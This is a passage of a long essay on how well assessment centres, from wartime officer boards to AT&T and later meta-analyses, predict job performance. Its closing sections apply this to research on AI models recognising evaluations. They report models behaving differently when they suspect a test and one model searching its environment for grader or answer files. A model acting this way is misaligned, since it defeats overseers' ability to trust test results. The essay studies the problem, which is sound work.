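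A researcher compared two psychiatrists who had served on the same board and had each interviewed 76 candidates. The board's grades correlated .41 with later results in training when the first psychiatrist sat on it, and −.12 when the second did. Chance would rarely produce so wide a gap between groups of that size, so the board's accuracy seems to have depended on who was on it. Somebody later presented the study as evidence for the value of psychiatric opinion, but left out the second psychiatrist's results and removed the original report's mention of him.

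Estimates of how well the boards predicted training grades differ. Vernon and Parry give .4 to .5 for studies done under properly controlled conditions after the war. Reeve found lower figures: .22 among 2,685 cadets in 1947, then .28 and .15 in two successive quarters of 1950. He put the usual range at .2 to .3. Reeve's range deserves more weight because he ran the long series of studies behind it himself, whereas Vernon and Parry do not give the details of theirs. Failure rates in training are less useful as evidence. Early supporters credited the boards when training units sent fewer cadets back to the ranks, but the War Office had meanwhile limited how many the units could reject.

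Performance in training was also an imperfect guide to performance in war. Among 329 British officers who had joined their units but not yet seen action, training grades correlated only .26 with their commanding officers' opinions of them. An American study found a correlation of .15 between ratings at officer school and later ratings in combat, though Vernon and Parry recalculated it from the published tables and got .32.

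The best British evidence from the field dates from 1945, just before the crossing of the Rhine. Commanding officers rated more than 500 infantry and artillery officers whom sixteen boards had passed. Their ratings had a correlation of .165 with the boards' grades, or about .35 after correction for range restriction. The grades predicted the ratings better for younger men. The uncorrected correlation was .23 for those aged 23 or under when they were assessed and .06 for those aged 28 or over. Vernon and Parry inferred that the boards had given too little weight to age and experience, which commanding officers valued highly.

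There is even less evidence about the work of the German military psychologists. Vernon and Parry cite a 1946 review that found no scientifically acceptable evidence of the value of German officer selection.

### A simulated war as the thing to predict

Twenty years later the US Army tried to get round the problem of unreliable appraisals by simulating combat and observing how officers performed in it. *Prediction of Officer Behavior in a Simulated Combat Situation* (Helme, Willemin and Grafton, 1974) describes how, in the early 1960s, about 4,000 new officers took a long set of tests soon after they joined. The tests covered general and technical knowledge, interests, background and attitudes, with a few physical tasks and some filmed problems of command. One to two years later, 900 of these officers spent three days in a simulated war at the Officer Evaluation Center at Fort McClellan,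 Alabama.

Each officer played an adviser to a friendly foreign army. The first day was peacetime office work. He inspected vehicles, corrected a unit's supply records and had to explain the errors to its hostile commander, and he did not get to bed until 10:30 p.m. Then an enemy invaded with nuclear weapons. At three in the morning he was on the radio, directing four survey teams who reported damaged roads and radiation levels. He then chose depot sites and assessed a captured weapon. Soon after midnight on the third day he abandoned the office and marched five miles through woods in the dark. He prepared a roadblock, planned the defence of a helicopter landing zone with a sergeant he could not control, and led a patrol until he was captured and interrogated.

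Observers recorded more than 2,000 details of each officer's conduct, which gave the researchers a much fuller measure of performance than a commander's hurried remarks. The data showed two broad, largely independent kinds of leadership, one in combat and one in technical and managerial work. An officer who led well at the roadblock was not especially likely to do well at reorganising a repair shop. This fits the OSS experience with changed assignments. A single overall rating does not show this difference, which matters most when deciding where to send an officer.

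The early tests moderately predicted each kind of leadership. A score for combat leadership, based on outdoor skills, interest in combat and experience of leading physical activities, correlated .36 with leadership in the combat tasks and .22 with persistence in carrying out a mission. Knowledge of mechanical matters correlated .40 with technical skill. Conduct in single tasks was harder to predict, and even the better correlations that Helme and colleagues singled out were only .16 to .25. Luck could explain the difference, since it may affect any one task considerably but even out over several.

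The study does not show that performance in a simulated war predicts performance in a real one, because the exercise was the outcome and the predictors were mostly questionnaires and tests of knowledge. In 1967 and 1968 the Army collected ratings of officers from the original sample, some of them serving in Vietnam, but Helme and colleagues left those results to later reports. Even with a careful measure of performance in the exercise, applied to 900 people, the predictors left most of the differences between officers unexplained.

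### Bad yardsticks or weak prediction?

Defenders of wartime assessment blamed its weak results on poor measures of performance and on the fact that they could follow up only people who had been selected. They had good evidence that stricter selection makes a test look less predictive. Vernon and Parry describe a new mechanics' branch of the Royal Navy in which the first 300 trainees were almost unselected, and a standard test score correlated .69 with their course results. After the Navy raised its standards, the correlation for the same test fell to .53 among the next 300 trainees and .38 among the 500 after them.

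Range restriction was severe for the Army's boards. They rejected most candidates, training removed more, and some weak officers drifted into unimportant posts. Vernon and Parry estimate that only about 15% of candidates reached the front line, so correcting the Rhine figure was right in principle. But they warn that the formula works properly only when selection was based on a known score. The boards relied partly on personal judgment, so the .35 is an informed guess. Range restriction explains less for the OSS, because its assessors rejected only about a quarter of their candidates and the correlations in the table already include a correction wherever the staff found that it made a real difference.

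Poor criteria cannot explain everything either, because other information predicted the same criteria better. Before 1945 the British boards' final grades correlated about .3 with results in training, while an intelligence rating alone reached .35. When researchers added education, type of school, age and time in the ranks to these two, the combined correlation was .58. Some of that may reflect instructors who favoured cadets from certain schools, and a formula fitted to one group usually does worse on the next. Even so, the boards could evidently have predicted training results better than they did. The OSS figures support the same conclusion. Returning colleagues' ratings of intelligence agreed fairly well with Station S's, but their ratings of emotional stability hardly agreed at all (.03). Stability is harder to see than intelligence, but the three days of staged frustration were supposed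 to overcome that difficulty.

Wartime assessment probably predicted overall performance modestly, with a true correlation of perhaps .3 or .4, and nobody seems to have shown that it could predict composure under fire. The usefulness of a modest correlation depends on how many candidates can do the job and how many are needed. Vernon and Parry imagine 1,000 candidates, of whom only 200 could do a certain job. An employer who needs 200 people would get 40 good ones by picking at random and 64 by using a test with a validity of .25. If 800 of the 1,000 could do the job and he needed 800, which is closer to the position of the OSS, the same test would reduce the number of failures among those he accepted from 160 to 136, but he would still turn away 136 people who could have done the job.

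## Did corporate assessment centres predict better, and what did they measure?

Wartime assessors could seldom follow their candidates for long, but a large, stable employer can follow the same people for decades. In 1956 the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), whose Bell System had about a million employees, began following young managers at six of its telephone companies.

### AT&T's Management Progress Study

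AT&T hired the psychologist Douglas Bray to study how managers' careers develop. He used an assessment centre to record what the managers were like at the start, then followed them. In *Reminiscing in Tempo*, Bray (2024) recalls that the project included eleven long interviews with each man over the next 20 years, and as many with people who had seen him at work. The first centre opened in St. Clair, Michigan, with a staff of eight psychologists. One of them, Donald Grant, had read about assessment centres but never taken part in one. In *Donald L. Grant*, Grant (2024) credits a colleague, John Hemphill, with much of the work on the group exercises and the in-basket.

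*The Personnel Assessment Center* (Vogels, 1973) describes how the study assessed 422 men. About two-thirds were graduates whom the companies had just hired, and the rest had started in non-management jobs and won early promotion. They came in groups of twelve for three and a half days of interviews, written tests, group discussions, an in-basket exercise and a small-business game. The staff then spent an hour or more on each man. Every assessor rated him independently on 25 qualities, and the staff predicted whether he would reach middle management within ten years.

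AT&T did not let managers use the reports when deciding on promotions, because that would have altered the careers Bray wanted to observe and spoiled the test of the predictions. Suppose assessors label 50 of 100 recruits "promising" at random, so the labels contain no information about the recruits. If the recruits' bosses read the labels and promote 30 of those labelled promising but only 10 of the others, the labels correlate .41 with promotion, which is higher than most real assessment centres achieve.

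By July 1965, 55 of the men had reached middle management, and the assessors had predicted this for 43 of them (78%). Another 73 were still at the lowest level of management, and the assessors had predicted that 69 of them (95%) would not reach the middle in ten years. But an employer needs to know how often a prediction comes true, which means grouping the same 128 men by prediction instead of by outcome. The assessors had expected 47 of them to reach middle management, and 43 did (91%). They had expected 81 not to, but 12 did (15%).

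This is equivalent to a correlation of about .75, far above anything in the wartime records, but it overstates the assessors' accuracy. The 128 men include only the clear successes and the clear laggards. Men who had got part of the way are left out, as are those who had left, and a test always looks more accurate when only the extremes are counted. The 1965 figures were also early, because AT&T ran the centres in the summers of 1956 to 1960 and none of the men had yet had his full ten years. Only about a fifth had reached middle management. *Study Bray & Howard (1983)*, in the World Database of Happiness, gives the levels of the 266 men who remained at the last follow-up, around 1980. By then 56% had reached the third of seven levels or higher, and only 12% were still on the first. The assessors could evidently tell who would rise fast, but the 1965 count doesn't show how well they could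 tell who would rise eventually.

AT&T tested the method again on salesmen, in a smaller study that is in some ways more convincing. A centre assessed 78 newly hired men whom the local companies had already judged fit for the job. Nobody told the men, their trainers or their supervisors the results. About six months later, a special team from headquarters watched each man deal with real customers and decided whether the way he prepared, made recommendations and closed sales met the company's standards. The study therefore judged the men on observed conduct rather than on a boss's opinion or a promotion. All 9 men whom the centre had rated "more than acceptable" met the standards, as did 26 of the 48 in the two middle categories, but only 2 of the 21 rated "unacceptable" did. The correlation was .51, and with so few men the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about .32 to .66, though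 even the lower figure would be respectable.

Few later studies were as clean, because the companies wanted to use the results. Managers at Michigan Bell learned about the research centre and wanted their own, so in 1958 they opened one to help choose foremen. By the early 1970s the Bell companies were running 70 centres. One AT&T follow-up found that 68% of the people promoted after an acceptable assessment were above-average performers, compared with 55% of those promoted before the programme began. The gain is modest, and the people who judged performance may have known which employees had passed.

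### Why the pooled estimates fell

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, usually as an average that gives large studies more weight. Gaugler and colleagues' 1987 meta-analysis used 107 coefficients from 50 studies, covering about 12,000 people. The average was .29 before correction and .37 after, and single coefficients ranged from −.25 to .78. Chance in small samples accounted for only about a third of the variation. Nearly half remained after the team allowed for every source of error it could estimate, so some centres probably did predict better than others.

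They divided .29 by .871 to correct for unreliable outcome measures, which gives .33, and then by .896 to correct for range restriction, which gives .37. The outcomes they pooled were ratings, promotions, salaries and training results. For supervisors' ratings of job performance alone, the average was .25 before correction and .36 after.

Twenty years later, *The validity of assessment centres for the prediction of supervisory performance ratings* (Hermelin, Lievens and Robertson, 2007) pooled 27 coefficients from studies completed since 1985, covering 5,850 people. The average was .17 as observed, .20 after correction for range restriction and .28 after a further correction for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings. The fall from .36 to .28 understates the change because Hermelin and colleagues assumed a lower reliability for supervisors' ratings than Gaugler and colleagues had (.52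 rather than .61), which produces a larger correction. Before any correction, the average fell by about a third, from .25 to .17.

Hermelin and colleagues suspected that employers had become choosier about whom they sent to an expensive centre. Screening out weaker applicants beforehand narrows the range of scores and so lowers the correlation. As evidence, they noted that ability tests taken alongside the centres correlated only .10 with later performance ratings, while older reviews gave .22 to .29 for ability tests used by themselves. The inference is reasonable, but the comparison now supports it less strongly, because a review of studies from this century found an average uncorrected correlation of only .16 between ability tests and job performance. Missing studies may also have inflated the average for assessment centres. Of the 27 coefficients, 20 lay above the weighted average, and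 the imbalance was greater among smaller studies, which would happen if some companies had not reported small studies with poor results.

A further revision came from an argument about the correction for range restriction. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain a flaw they had identified the year before in decades of pooled estimates. In a predictive study, the employer tests applicants, hires some and measures their performance later. In a concurrent study, the employer tests people who already work there. Range restriction can be severe in predictive studies because the employer may have hired on the test itself. It is usually slight in concurrent studies because the employer chose those workers in some other way. Only predictive studies supply the figures for calculating the correction, and reviewers had applied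 the average correction from those studies to all the others, even though about 80% of the studies were concurrent.

An invented example shows the size of the error. Five studies each find a correlation of .25. One is predictive, and the scores of the people hired spread only .6 times as widely as those of the applicants. The standard correction is

corrected r = (r/u) / √(1 − r² + r²/u²)

where u is that ratio of spreads. With r = .25 and u = .6 it gives .40. If the other four studies have no restriction at all, the proper average of the five is .28. A reviewer who corrects all five alike reports .40.

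Critics replied that range restriction can matter in concurrent studies too. Sackett and colleagues accept this but argue that it happens only in unusual conditions, when the original hiring method correlates above .70 with the test under study and the employer hired no more than about one applicant in ten. When the degree of restriction is unknown, they prefer not to correct for it. That seems the better policy for a reviewer, though it will make some estimates too low, likely including those for centres that admit only pre-screened candidates.

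Their revised estimate for assessment centres was .29. They later raised it to .33 because supervisors agree less about managers (a reliability of .46) than about other workers, and most people who attend centres are managers or candidates for management. Multiplying .33 by the square root of .46 removes the correction for this disagreement and gives about .22.

| Pooled estimate | Criterion | Before correcting for unreliable criteria | Fully corrected |
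|---|---|---|---|
| Gaugler and colleagues | all kinds | .29 | .37 |
| Gaugler and colleagues | job performance ratings | .25 | .36 |
| Hermelin and colleagues | job performance ratings | .17 | .28 |
| Sackett and colleagues, first estimate | overall job performance | .22 | .29 |
| Sackett and colleagues, revised | overall job performance | .22 | .33 |

The first three figures before correction are observed values. The two values of .22 come from working backwards and may be partly corrected for range restriction.

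The dispute over range restriction mattered less for centres than for ability tests, whose estimated validity fell from .51 to .31. Gaugler and colleagues had made only a small correction for range restriction, and removing it would lower their estimate from .37 to .33. The rest of the fall, to .29, must have other causes, probably the weaker results of newer studies and the narrower criterion. Moving from .37 to .29 lowers the chance that someone in the top half at the centre is also in the top half at work by only three percentage points, from 62% to 59%. Corporate centres therefore seem to have predicted about as well as the wartime programmes, even though the companies knew far more about the jobs.

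Validity also varies between centres. By Sackett and colleagues' first estimate, about one centre in ten has a corrected validity below .17, and about one in ten above .41. An employer that has never followed up its own candidates does not know where its centre falls.

### Predicting performance, or predicting opinions

Assessment centres have always been best at predicting managers' opinions of how far someone could go. Gaugler and colleagues found an average correlation of .40 with ratings of potential (.53 after correction), compared with .25 with ratings of performance (.36 after correction). An earlier review had found the same ranking. A simple explanation is that assessors are also trying to judge potential. Performance in the present job also depends on customers, colleagues and supplies that the person doesn't control.

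A more damaging explanation is that assessors know what kind of person the company promotes and pick that person. A company whose managers mistake confidence for competence could then run a centre that correctly predicts promotions and helps it to promote the wrong people for years. *Why Do Assessment Centers Work?* (1987), by the psychologists Richard Klimoski and Mary Brickner, includes this among several ways a centre could predict success without detecting the traits it is meant to measure. Bosses might act on the results, or a good result might give a candidate the confidence or opportunities to do well. Assessors might also be picking up intelligence, or inferring future performance from what they learn about a candidate's past.

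Studies that withheld results partly rebut this charge. If contamination were producing the correlations, they should be weaker in those studies, but Gaugler and colleagues found that they were not. Average corrected validity was .43 when candidates got no feedback and .39 when they did. Across 105 coefficients, the opportunity for contamination was almost unrelated to validity. Grouped by the purpose of the centre, the three studies of centres run purely for research had the highest average validity, .42 before correction and .48 after. The one exception was rated potential, which was already the most suspect criterion. Its coefficients were higher when candidates had received feedback, although only about a dozen coefficients bear on this point.

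Withholding results from a candidate's boss cannot remove a stereotype that the boss and the assessors share. The boss may still admire the same manner that impressed the assessors, and Gaugler and colleagues conceded that this might have affected their figures. But they also found that centres with psychologists as assessors predicted better than centres with managers. If predicting well were only a matter of knowing whom the company likes, the managers should have done better. The AT&T study of salesmen is further evidence that shared stereotypes are not the whole explanation, since its observers judged specific conduct with customers. However, the observers came from the same company and applied its standards of good selling, and nobody reported whether the men who met those standards sold more.

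Direct contamination seems to explain little of the average correlation, and shared opinion seems to explain an unknown part of it, probably the most for ratings of potential. Of the reported figures, .53 is the hardest to defend as the accuracy of assessment centres.

### The exercise effect

Besides an overall rating, centres score candidates on separate "dimensions" such as leadership or planning. Meriac (2014) observes that these dimensions have been central to how organisations design, score and interpret centres since the method began. Typical reports list a candidate's strengths and weaknesses. An employer may send someone who scores low on communication to a public speaking course, which makes sense only if the score measures communication.

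If a centre measures leadership, a candidate who leads well in the group discussion should also tend to show leadership in the in-basket. Ratings of one dimension in two exercises should therefore agree, and agree more closely than ratings of two different dimensions in one exercise. Researchers usually find a different pattern, which the following invented correlations illustrate.

| | Leadership, discussion | Planning, discussion | Leadership, in-basket | Planning, in-basket |
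|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership, discussion | 1 | | | |
| Planning, discussion | .60 | 1 | | |
| Leadership, in-basket | .20 | .15 | 1 | |
| Planning, in-basket | .15 | .20 | .60 | 1 |

Ratings of leadership in the discussion correlate .60 with ratings of planning in the same discussion, but only .20 with ratings of leadership in the in-basket. A rating depends much more on the exercise it came from than on the dimension it was for. Psychologists call this the exercise effect.

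The table also shows that the dimensions account for little of the variance in ratings, which is a measure of how much the ratings differ. Two ratings correlate to the extent that they share sources of variance. Ratings of different dimensions in different exercises share only the candidate's general standard, and they correlate .15, so general standard accounts for 15% of the variance. Ratings of the same dimension in different exercises also share the dimension, and they correlate .20, so the dimension adds 5%. Ratings of different dimensions in the same exercise share the general standard and the exercise, and they correlate .60, so how the candidate did in that exercise accounts for 45% (.60 minus .15). The remaining 35% is error and anything specific to the single rating.

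Paul Sackett and George Dreher drew attention to the problem in *Constructs and Assessment Center Dimensions* (1982), which examined ratings from centres in three organisations. In all three, ratings of different dimensions in the same exercise agreed more closely than ratings of the same dimension in different exercises. In two of the three, the latter hardly agreed at all. Factor analysis, which looks for groups of ratings that rise and fall together, grouped the ratings by exercise.

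Designers at first blamed the assessors, who might form a general impression of a candidate in each exercise and let it influence every rating in that exercise. They tried using fewer dimensions, giving assessors checklists of specific behaviours, training them longer, and having them rate each dimension only after seeing all the exercises. They also tried telling candidates which dimensions counted, which raises the separate issue of candidates guessing what assessors want. Some of these measures helped, but the exercise effect remained.

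Assessors may not be the main cause of the exercise effect. Filip Lievens (2002) had several kinds of assessor rate videotaped candidates whose performances followed different patterns. The assessors' ratings of each dimension agreed across exercises when a candidate had performed consistently and differed when he had not. Much of the exercise effect may therefore accurately reflect people who lead well in a meeting and badly on paper. This is a bigger problem for the dimensions than assessor error would be, because it suggests that there is often no steady quality of "leadership" for a centre to find.

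*Everything That You Have Ever Been Told About Assessment Center Ratings Is Confounded* (2016), by Duncan Jackson and colleagues, is the most careful attempt to separate the sources of variance in assessment-centre ratings. Earlier studies had often mixed the effects of dimensions with those of assessors or exercises. Using ratings of 698 candidates, Jackson's team estimated each source separately and attributed at most 1.11% of the variance to dimensions. Candidates' general performance and their performance in particular exercises accounted for nearly all the reliable variance.

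A centre can still predict well under these conditions because averaging increases the share of the score that comes from whatever the ratings have in common. Suppose, using the same invented shares, that a centre averages ratings of six dimensions in each of five exercises. The candidate's general standard is present in all thirty ratings, so it stays at .15. The exercise part falls to a fifth of .45, or .09, and the other two parts fall almost to zero. General standard now makes up about 58% of the variance in the overall score, up from 15% in a single rating. The exercise part may also help prediction, since someone who does well in a staged meeting will probably do well in real ones.

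Ratings of individual dimensions can even appear to predict job performance. Hermelin and colleagues cite a review in which ratings of six dimensions, including communication, drive and problem solving, had validities between .25 and .39. But if all six ratings mostly reflect the same general standard, each will predict job performance whether or not it measures the quality it is named after. So an employer can have good grounds for hiring the candidate with the best overall score but almost none for telling him that his weakness is planning. Similarly, if an AI model's behaviour changes from scenario to scenario, its test scores can predict an outcome without explaining it.

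### Whether a centre adds to cheaper tests

If the general standard were only intelligence, an employer could measure it with a half-hour written test. A 1969 study at IBM raised a similar doubt by comparing the company's two-day centre with personnel files. Two experienced managers read the files of 47 colleagues and rated their potential, and these ratings correlated .46 with the centre's. The researcher, John Hinrichs, suggested that a careful look at the files might provide much of the same information. Vogels recounts that the psychologist Marvin Dunnette objected that a correlation of .46 leaves almost 80% of the variance in the centre's ratings unexplained. Dunnette's arithmetic was right, but the unexplained part could be either new information or error, and only a comparison with later performance can show which.

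What matters to the employer is incremental validity, which is how much a centre improves a prediction already based on cheaper tests. For two predictors, the best possible combined correlation R is given by

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are their separate validities and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Suppose that ability scores and centre ratings correlate .50. On the older estimates, .51 for ability and .37 for centres, R is .53. The centre then adds .02 to what the ability test does alone, and hardly anyone would pay for that. With the revised estimates of .31 and .33 from Sackett and colleagues, R is .37 and the centre adds .06. If the validity of ability tests is only .23, as the review of studies from this century found, the centre adds .11. The technical argument about range restriction thus changes the answer to a practical question. Centres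 look more worthwhile than they did in the 1990s, although their own estimated validity has fallen, because the estimate for the rival test has fallen further.

Direct comparisons also favour assessment centres. In *Assessment Centers Versus Cognitive Ability Tests*, Sackett, Shewach and Keiser (2017) gathered 17 samples in which the same people had taken both and researchers had used the same criterion for each. The average corrected validity was .44 for the centres and .22 for the ability tests. These samples may overstate the centres' advantage, because many of the candidates had probably already passed an ability test. But most employers use centres this way, after cheaper tests have screened out some candidates.

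*Further Evidence for the Validity of Assessment Center Dimensions* (2008), a meta-analysis by John Meriac and colleagues, combined ratings from centres with measures of ability and personality. The ratings overlapped only partly with both kinds of test, and they explained a sizeable share of the differences in job performance beyond what the tests explained. So the general standard that centres detect is not just intelligence or a personality profile that a questionnaire could capture. Centres seem to add something more, most likely because candidates have to deal with other people while somebody watches. Whether this justifies several days of assessors' time depends on how much a better manager is worth to the employer.

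### Success on ordinary days

Almost all of this evidence concerns careers in large organisations in peacetime. Gaugler and colleagues sorted their outcomes into ratings of performance, ratings of potential, ratings on the centre's own dimensions, training results, and advancement in pay or rank. A supervisor's annual rating covers about 250 working days, most of them routine. A manager who would handle an emergency disastrously may still get a good rating, because most years pass without one.

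Even the ratings of ordinary work are vague. Sackett and colleagues note that studies often don't record whether "overall performance" meant getting tasks done, helping colleagues or avoiding misconduct. Hermelin and colleagues knew of no study that had linked centre ratings to helpful conduct beyond the job's formal duties, which is surprising because observing how people treat one another is supposed to be a strength of the method.

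The corporate studies can help an employer identify who is likely to become a well-regarded manager, but they contain almost nothing about who will falsify the accounts under pressure or freeze when the plant is on fire. IBM did follow 1,086 employees who had been through its centres and counted demotions from first-level management. Among sales staff, nobody in the highest-rated group was demoted, compared with 19% of the lowest-rated group. So few people were involved that the difference could have been chance, and demotion is a mild failure.

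## What changes when the subject knows it is being tested?

Candidates at an assessment centre know somebody is judging them, and have to keep up their best behaviour for only a few days. At work they have to keep it up for years, often with nobody watching. Psychologists distinguish typical performance, what people ordinarily do, from maximum performance, what they do when they know somebody is judging them and try their best.

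### Cashiers in a test and on an ordinary shift

Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli compared supermarket cashiers' maximum and typical speeds in *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance* (1988). To measure maximum speed, they timed cashiers who knew they were being tested and had been told to do their best on a standard load of groceries. To measure typical speed, they used electronic till records from ordinary shifts, without telling the cashiers they were being measured. The correlation was only about .15 among new cashiers and a little over .3 among experienced ones. A new cashier in the faster half on the test therefore had about a 55% chance of being in the faster half at work.

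According to *Working Hard and Working Smart* (Klehe and Anderson, 2007), people show their maximum performance on a test when they know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to concentrate for only a short time. Nearly everybody then tries hard, so the remaining differences between people are mostly in ability, whereas on an ordinary day people also differ in how hard they try.

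Klehe and Anderson checked this with 138 students, who spent a tedious hour and a half looking up the prices of computer parts on two shops' websites. When the students were being evaluated, they tried harder, and their performance depended more on knowledge and skill and less on effort. Cashiers may be a fairly extreme case, because across later studies the correlation between typical and maximum performance averages about .42 after correction. Even so, an employer who tests people openly learns more about their ability than about how they will usually perform.

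### Candidates who guess the criteria

Candidates also try to work out what the assessors want. *A Different Look at Why Selection Procedures Work* (Kleinmann, Ingold and colleagues, 2011) reviews research on this going back to Martin Kleinmann's 1993 experiments. After each exercise, the researchers ask candidates to write down which qualities they think the assessors were rating. Trained raters then compare these guesses with the real list and score them from 0 to 3. Candidates vary widely in how accurately they guess, and those who guess more accurately get higher ratings, with correlations between .23 and .49 across assessment centres, interviews and personality questionnaires. In the 1993 study, candidates also got better ratings on the qualities they had identified than on the ones they had missed.

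Part of a candidate's score reflects skill at working out what the test is measuring, but that skill also seems to help at work. In one study, spotting the criteria correlated .27 with supervisors' ratings of job performance, while the assessment centre's own ratings correlated .21. After the researchers controlled for how well candidates had spotted the criteria, the centre's remaining correlation was not statistically significant. Kleinmann and colleagues infer that centres predict performance partly because their ratings reflect this skill. Managers need it too, because they have to work out what their superiors will judge them on without being given a list. The skill correlates only .20 to .30 with tests of mental ability, so it is not just intelligence.

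If this is right, telling every candidate the criteria should make an assessment centre predict worse, and two experiments suggest that it does. In one, ratings from a centre that announced its criteria correlated .34 with ratings from a second centre, compared with .62 when the first centre kept its criteria hidden. In the other, trainees' directiveness in a flight simulator correlated with their directiveness in the cockpit a year later at .43 if they had not known what the simulator exercise was for, and at −.02 if they had known. Both experiments have weaknesses. In the first, the second centre also hid its criteria, so skill at guessing them would have raised the .62 whether or not that skill helps at work. In the other, the trainees described their own conduct in the cockpit. *Transparency of Dimensions in Assessment Centers* sets out a reasonable argument that announcing the criteria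 should instead make ratings predict better, because it gives everybody the same chance and removes noise.

Which argument is right probably depends on what the test is meant to predict. Managers have to guess what their supervisors expect, so a candidate for manager who reads the assessors well has shown a relevant skill. But an employer may want to know whether a clerk will steal when the office is empty, and a clerk who is good at working out what assessors want will look honest whether or not he is. Similarly, AI developers often want to know what a model will do when nobody is checking.

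### Whether models can recognise a test

The main worry with an AI model is learned behaviour rather than effort. Training may have taught the model to behave well when its input looks like a test, and it may behave differently when its input doesn't. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without acting differently, so researchers need separate evidence that the model recognised the test and that this changed its behaviour.

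*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which. The usual score for this, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores .5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The best score was .83 overall and .95 on transcripts of agents, which carry out tasks with tools.

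Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *EvalDetectBench* with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. Scores ranged from .76 to .89, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. If that trend has continued, the stronger models released since then recognise tests even more reliably.

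Such scores are less reliable than they look. Li and colleagues found that a badly chosen set of questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08, which is more than the gap between many of the models. The models were also more likely to judge a conversation to be real use if it was written by Claude rather than another model, so the mix of transcripts can change which model scores highest.

Models that seem to recognise a test may sometimes be responding to its formatting, since benchmark questions tend to have numbered options and stock phrases. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) varied format and context separately across 5,733 prompts. With format controlled, the best open model scored only .622, and several that had seemed to recognise tests did no better than guessing. These were mostly modest models, and the leading ones may rely on subtler clues. But testers can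 remove some clues. In one trial, testers built simulated coding tasks around a tool that their colleagues used for real work, and leading models were close to chance at telling the simulated sessions from the real ones.

### Whether models mention it

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for remarks about being tested. The rates vary widely. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review of the subject, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made such remarks in 10 to 15% of Anthropic's behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models. Li and colleagues cite another figure from the report Anthropic published with the same model, a rise from 20% to 80% during training. The two sets of figures presumably come from different tests. In the staged scenarios of *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, most open models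 hardly ever mentioned a test.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) notes that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results were unreliable.

A low rate is harder to interpret. Heidari and colleagues looked for signs of test recognition inside six open models by comparing each model's internal activity when it was told of a real user and when it was told of an AI evaluator. They then used the difference to sort other prompts into tests and real use, which scored above .7 at the best layer of each model. Yet at least 93.9% of every model's replies to a set of honesty questions showed no awareness of being tested. The internal signal also failed to predict which replies would show awareness. The correlation never exceeded .19, and in most of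 the models a randomly chosen signal predicted them just as well. Either the models registered a test without mentioning it, or the internal signal reflected something else, such as the prompt's format.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic translated the model's internal activity into sentences, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers. The sentences referred to a test more than 5% of the time on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 where the model had not mentioned a test in writing. But they also did so 4% of the time on real conversations, so a result just above 5% means little. There is also no known right answer to check the translations against.

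*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model that identifies a test when asked about it may not have done so while answering. Testers therefore can't rely on asking the model afterwards, the way the OSS staff asked candidates what they had made of the Construction task.

Models sometimes suspect a test when they are talking to a real person, so measuring how often they say they are being tested requires a baseline from real conversations. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) provides one for the company's open model Beam. Reflection wanted to check "evaluability", its term for whether results from tests before release can be trusted to carry over to the released model. An automated judge read Beam's reasoning and answers and flagged every statement by Beam that it was being tested. Reflection ran this check on its own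 safety tests and on prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

Beam mentioned a test about as often in most of the safety tests as it did on the WildChat prompts, and less often than a rival model, Inkling 1T. The exception was the jailbreak tests, where a user tries to trick the model into breaking its rules. Reflection expected a higher rate there because the model sometimes remarks that the user is attempting a jailbreak, which Reflection suspects helps it resist.

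This comparison is more useful than a rate by itself. If Beam had mentioned tests ten times as often in the safety tests as on the WildChat prompts, Reflection would have known that its tests stood out. But similar rates only show that the safety tests didn't lead Beam to mention testing more often, and Reflection warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Reflection also used WildChat as a substitute for Beam's own traffic, whereas OpenAI has made a similar comparison using conversations from its own users.

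Another part of Reflection's report suggests that Beam does treat some tasks as tests. During a DNA design exercise, it searched its working environment for files whose names suggested graders, rubrics or expected answers. It found nothing useful, and a model that never searched got a perfect score. Still, Beam probably recognised the exercise as a test, since it looked for the answers.

### Whether behaviour changes

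To find out whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, researchers have tried making the test look real, altering the model's internal activity, and editing what the model writes.

Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) made test prompts look more real in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*. They started with 371 role-play scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive answer for comparison. A language model reworded every scenario to sound like an ordinary request with the same meaning, and six models then answered both versions. All six gave fewer deceptive answers to the realistic version. The average fall was 9.4 percentage points according to the published counts, which do not match the paper's headline figure of 12.4. Much of the fall came from Claude Opus 4.1, whose deceptive answers fell by 28 points, mostly because it refused more often. The average fall for the other five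 models was under 6 points, and the smallest model's fall could have been due to chance.

In these scenarios, the models were more deceptive with the original wording than with realistic prompts, which is the opposite of what Xiong and colleagues conclude when they call scores on test-like prompts too optimistic. The rewording also had limited success, since only 26% of the reworded prompts looked like real use by the team's own measure, up from 15%. The new prompts were shorter and more conversational too, which may change how a model responds whether or not it suspects a test.

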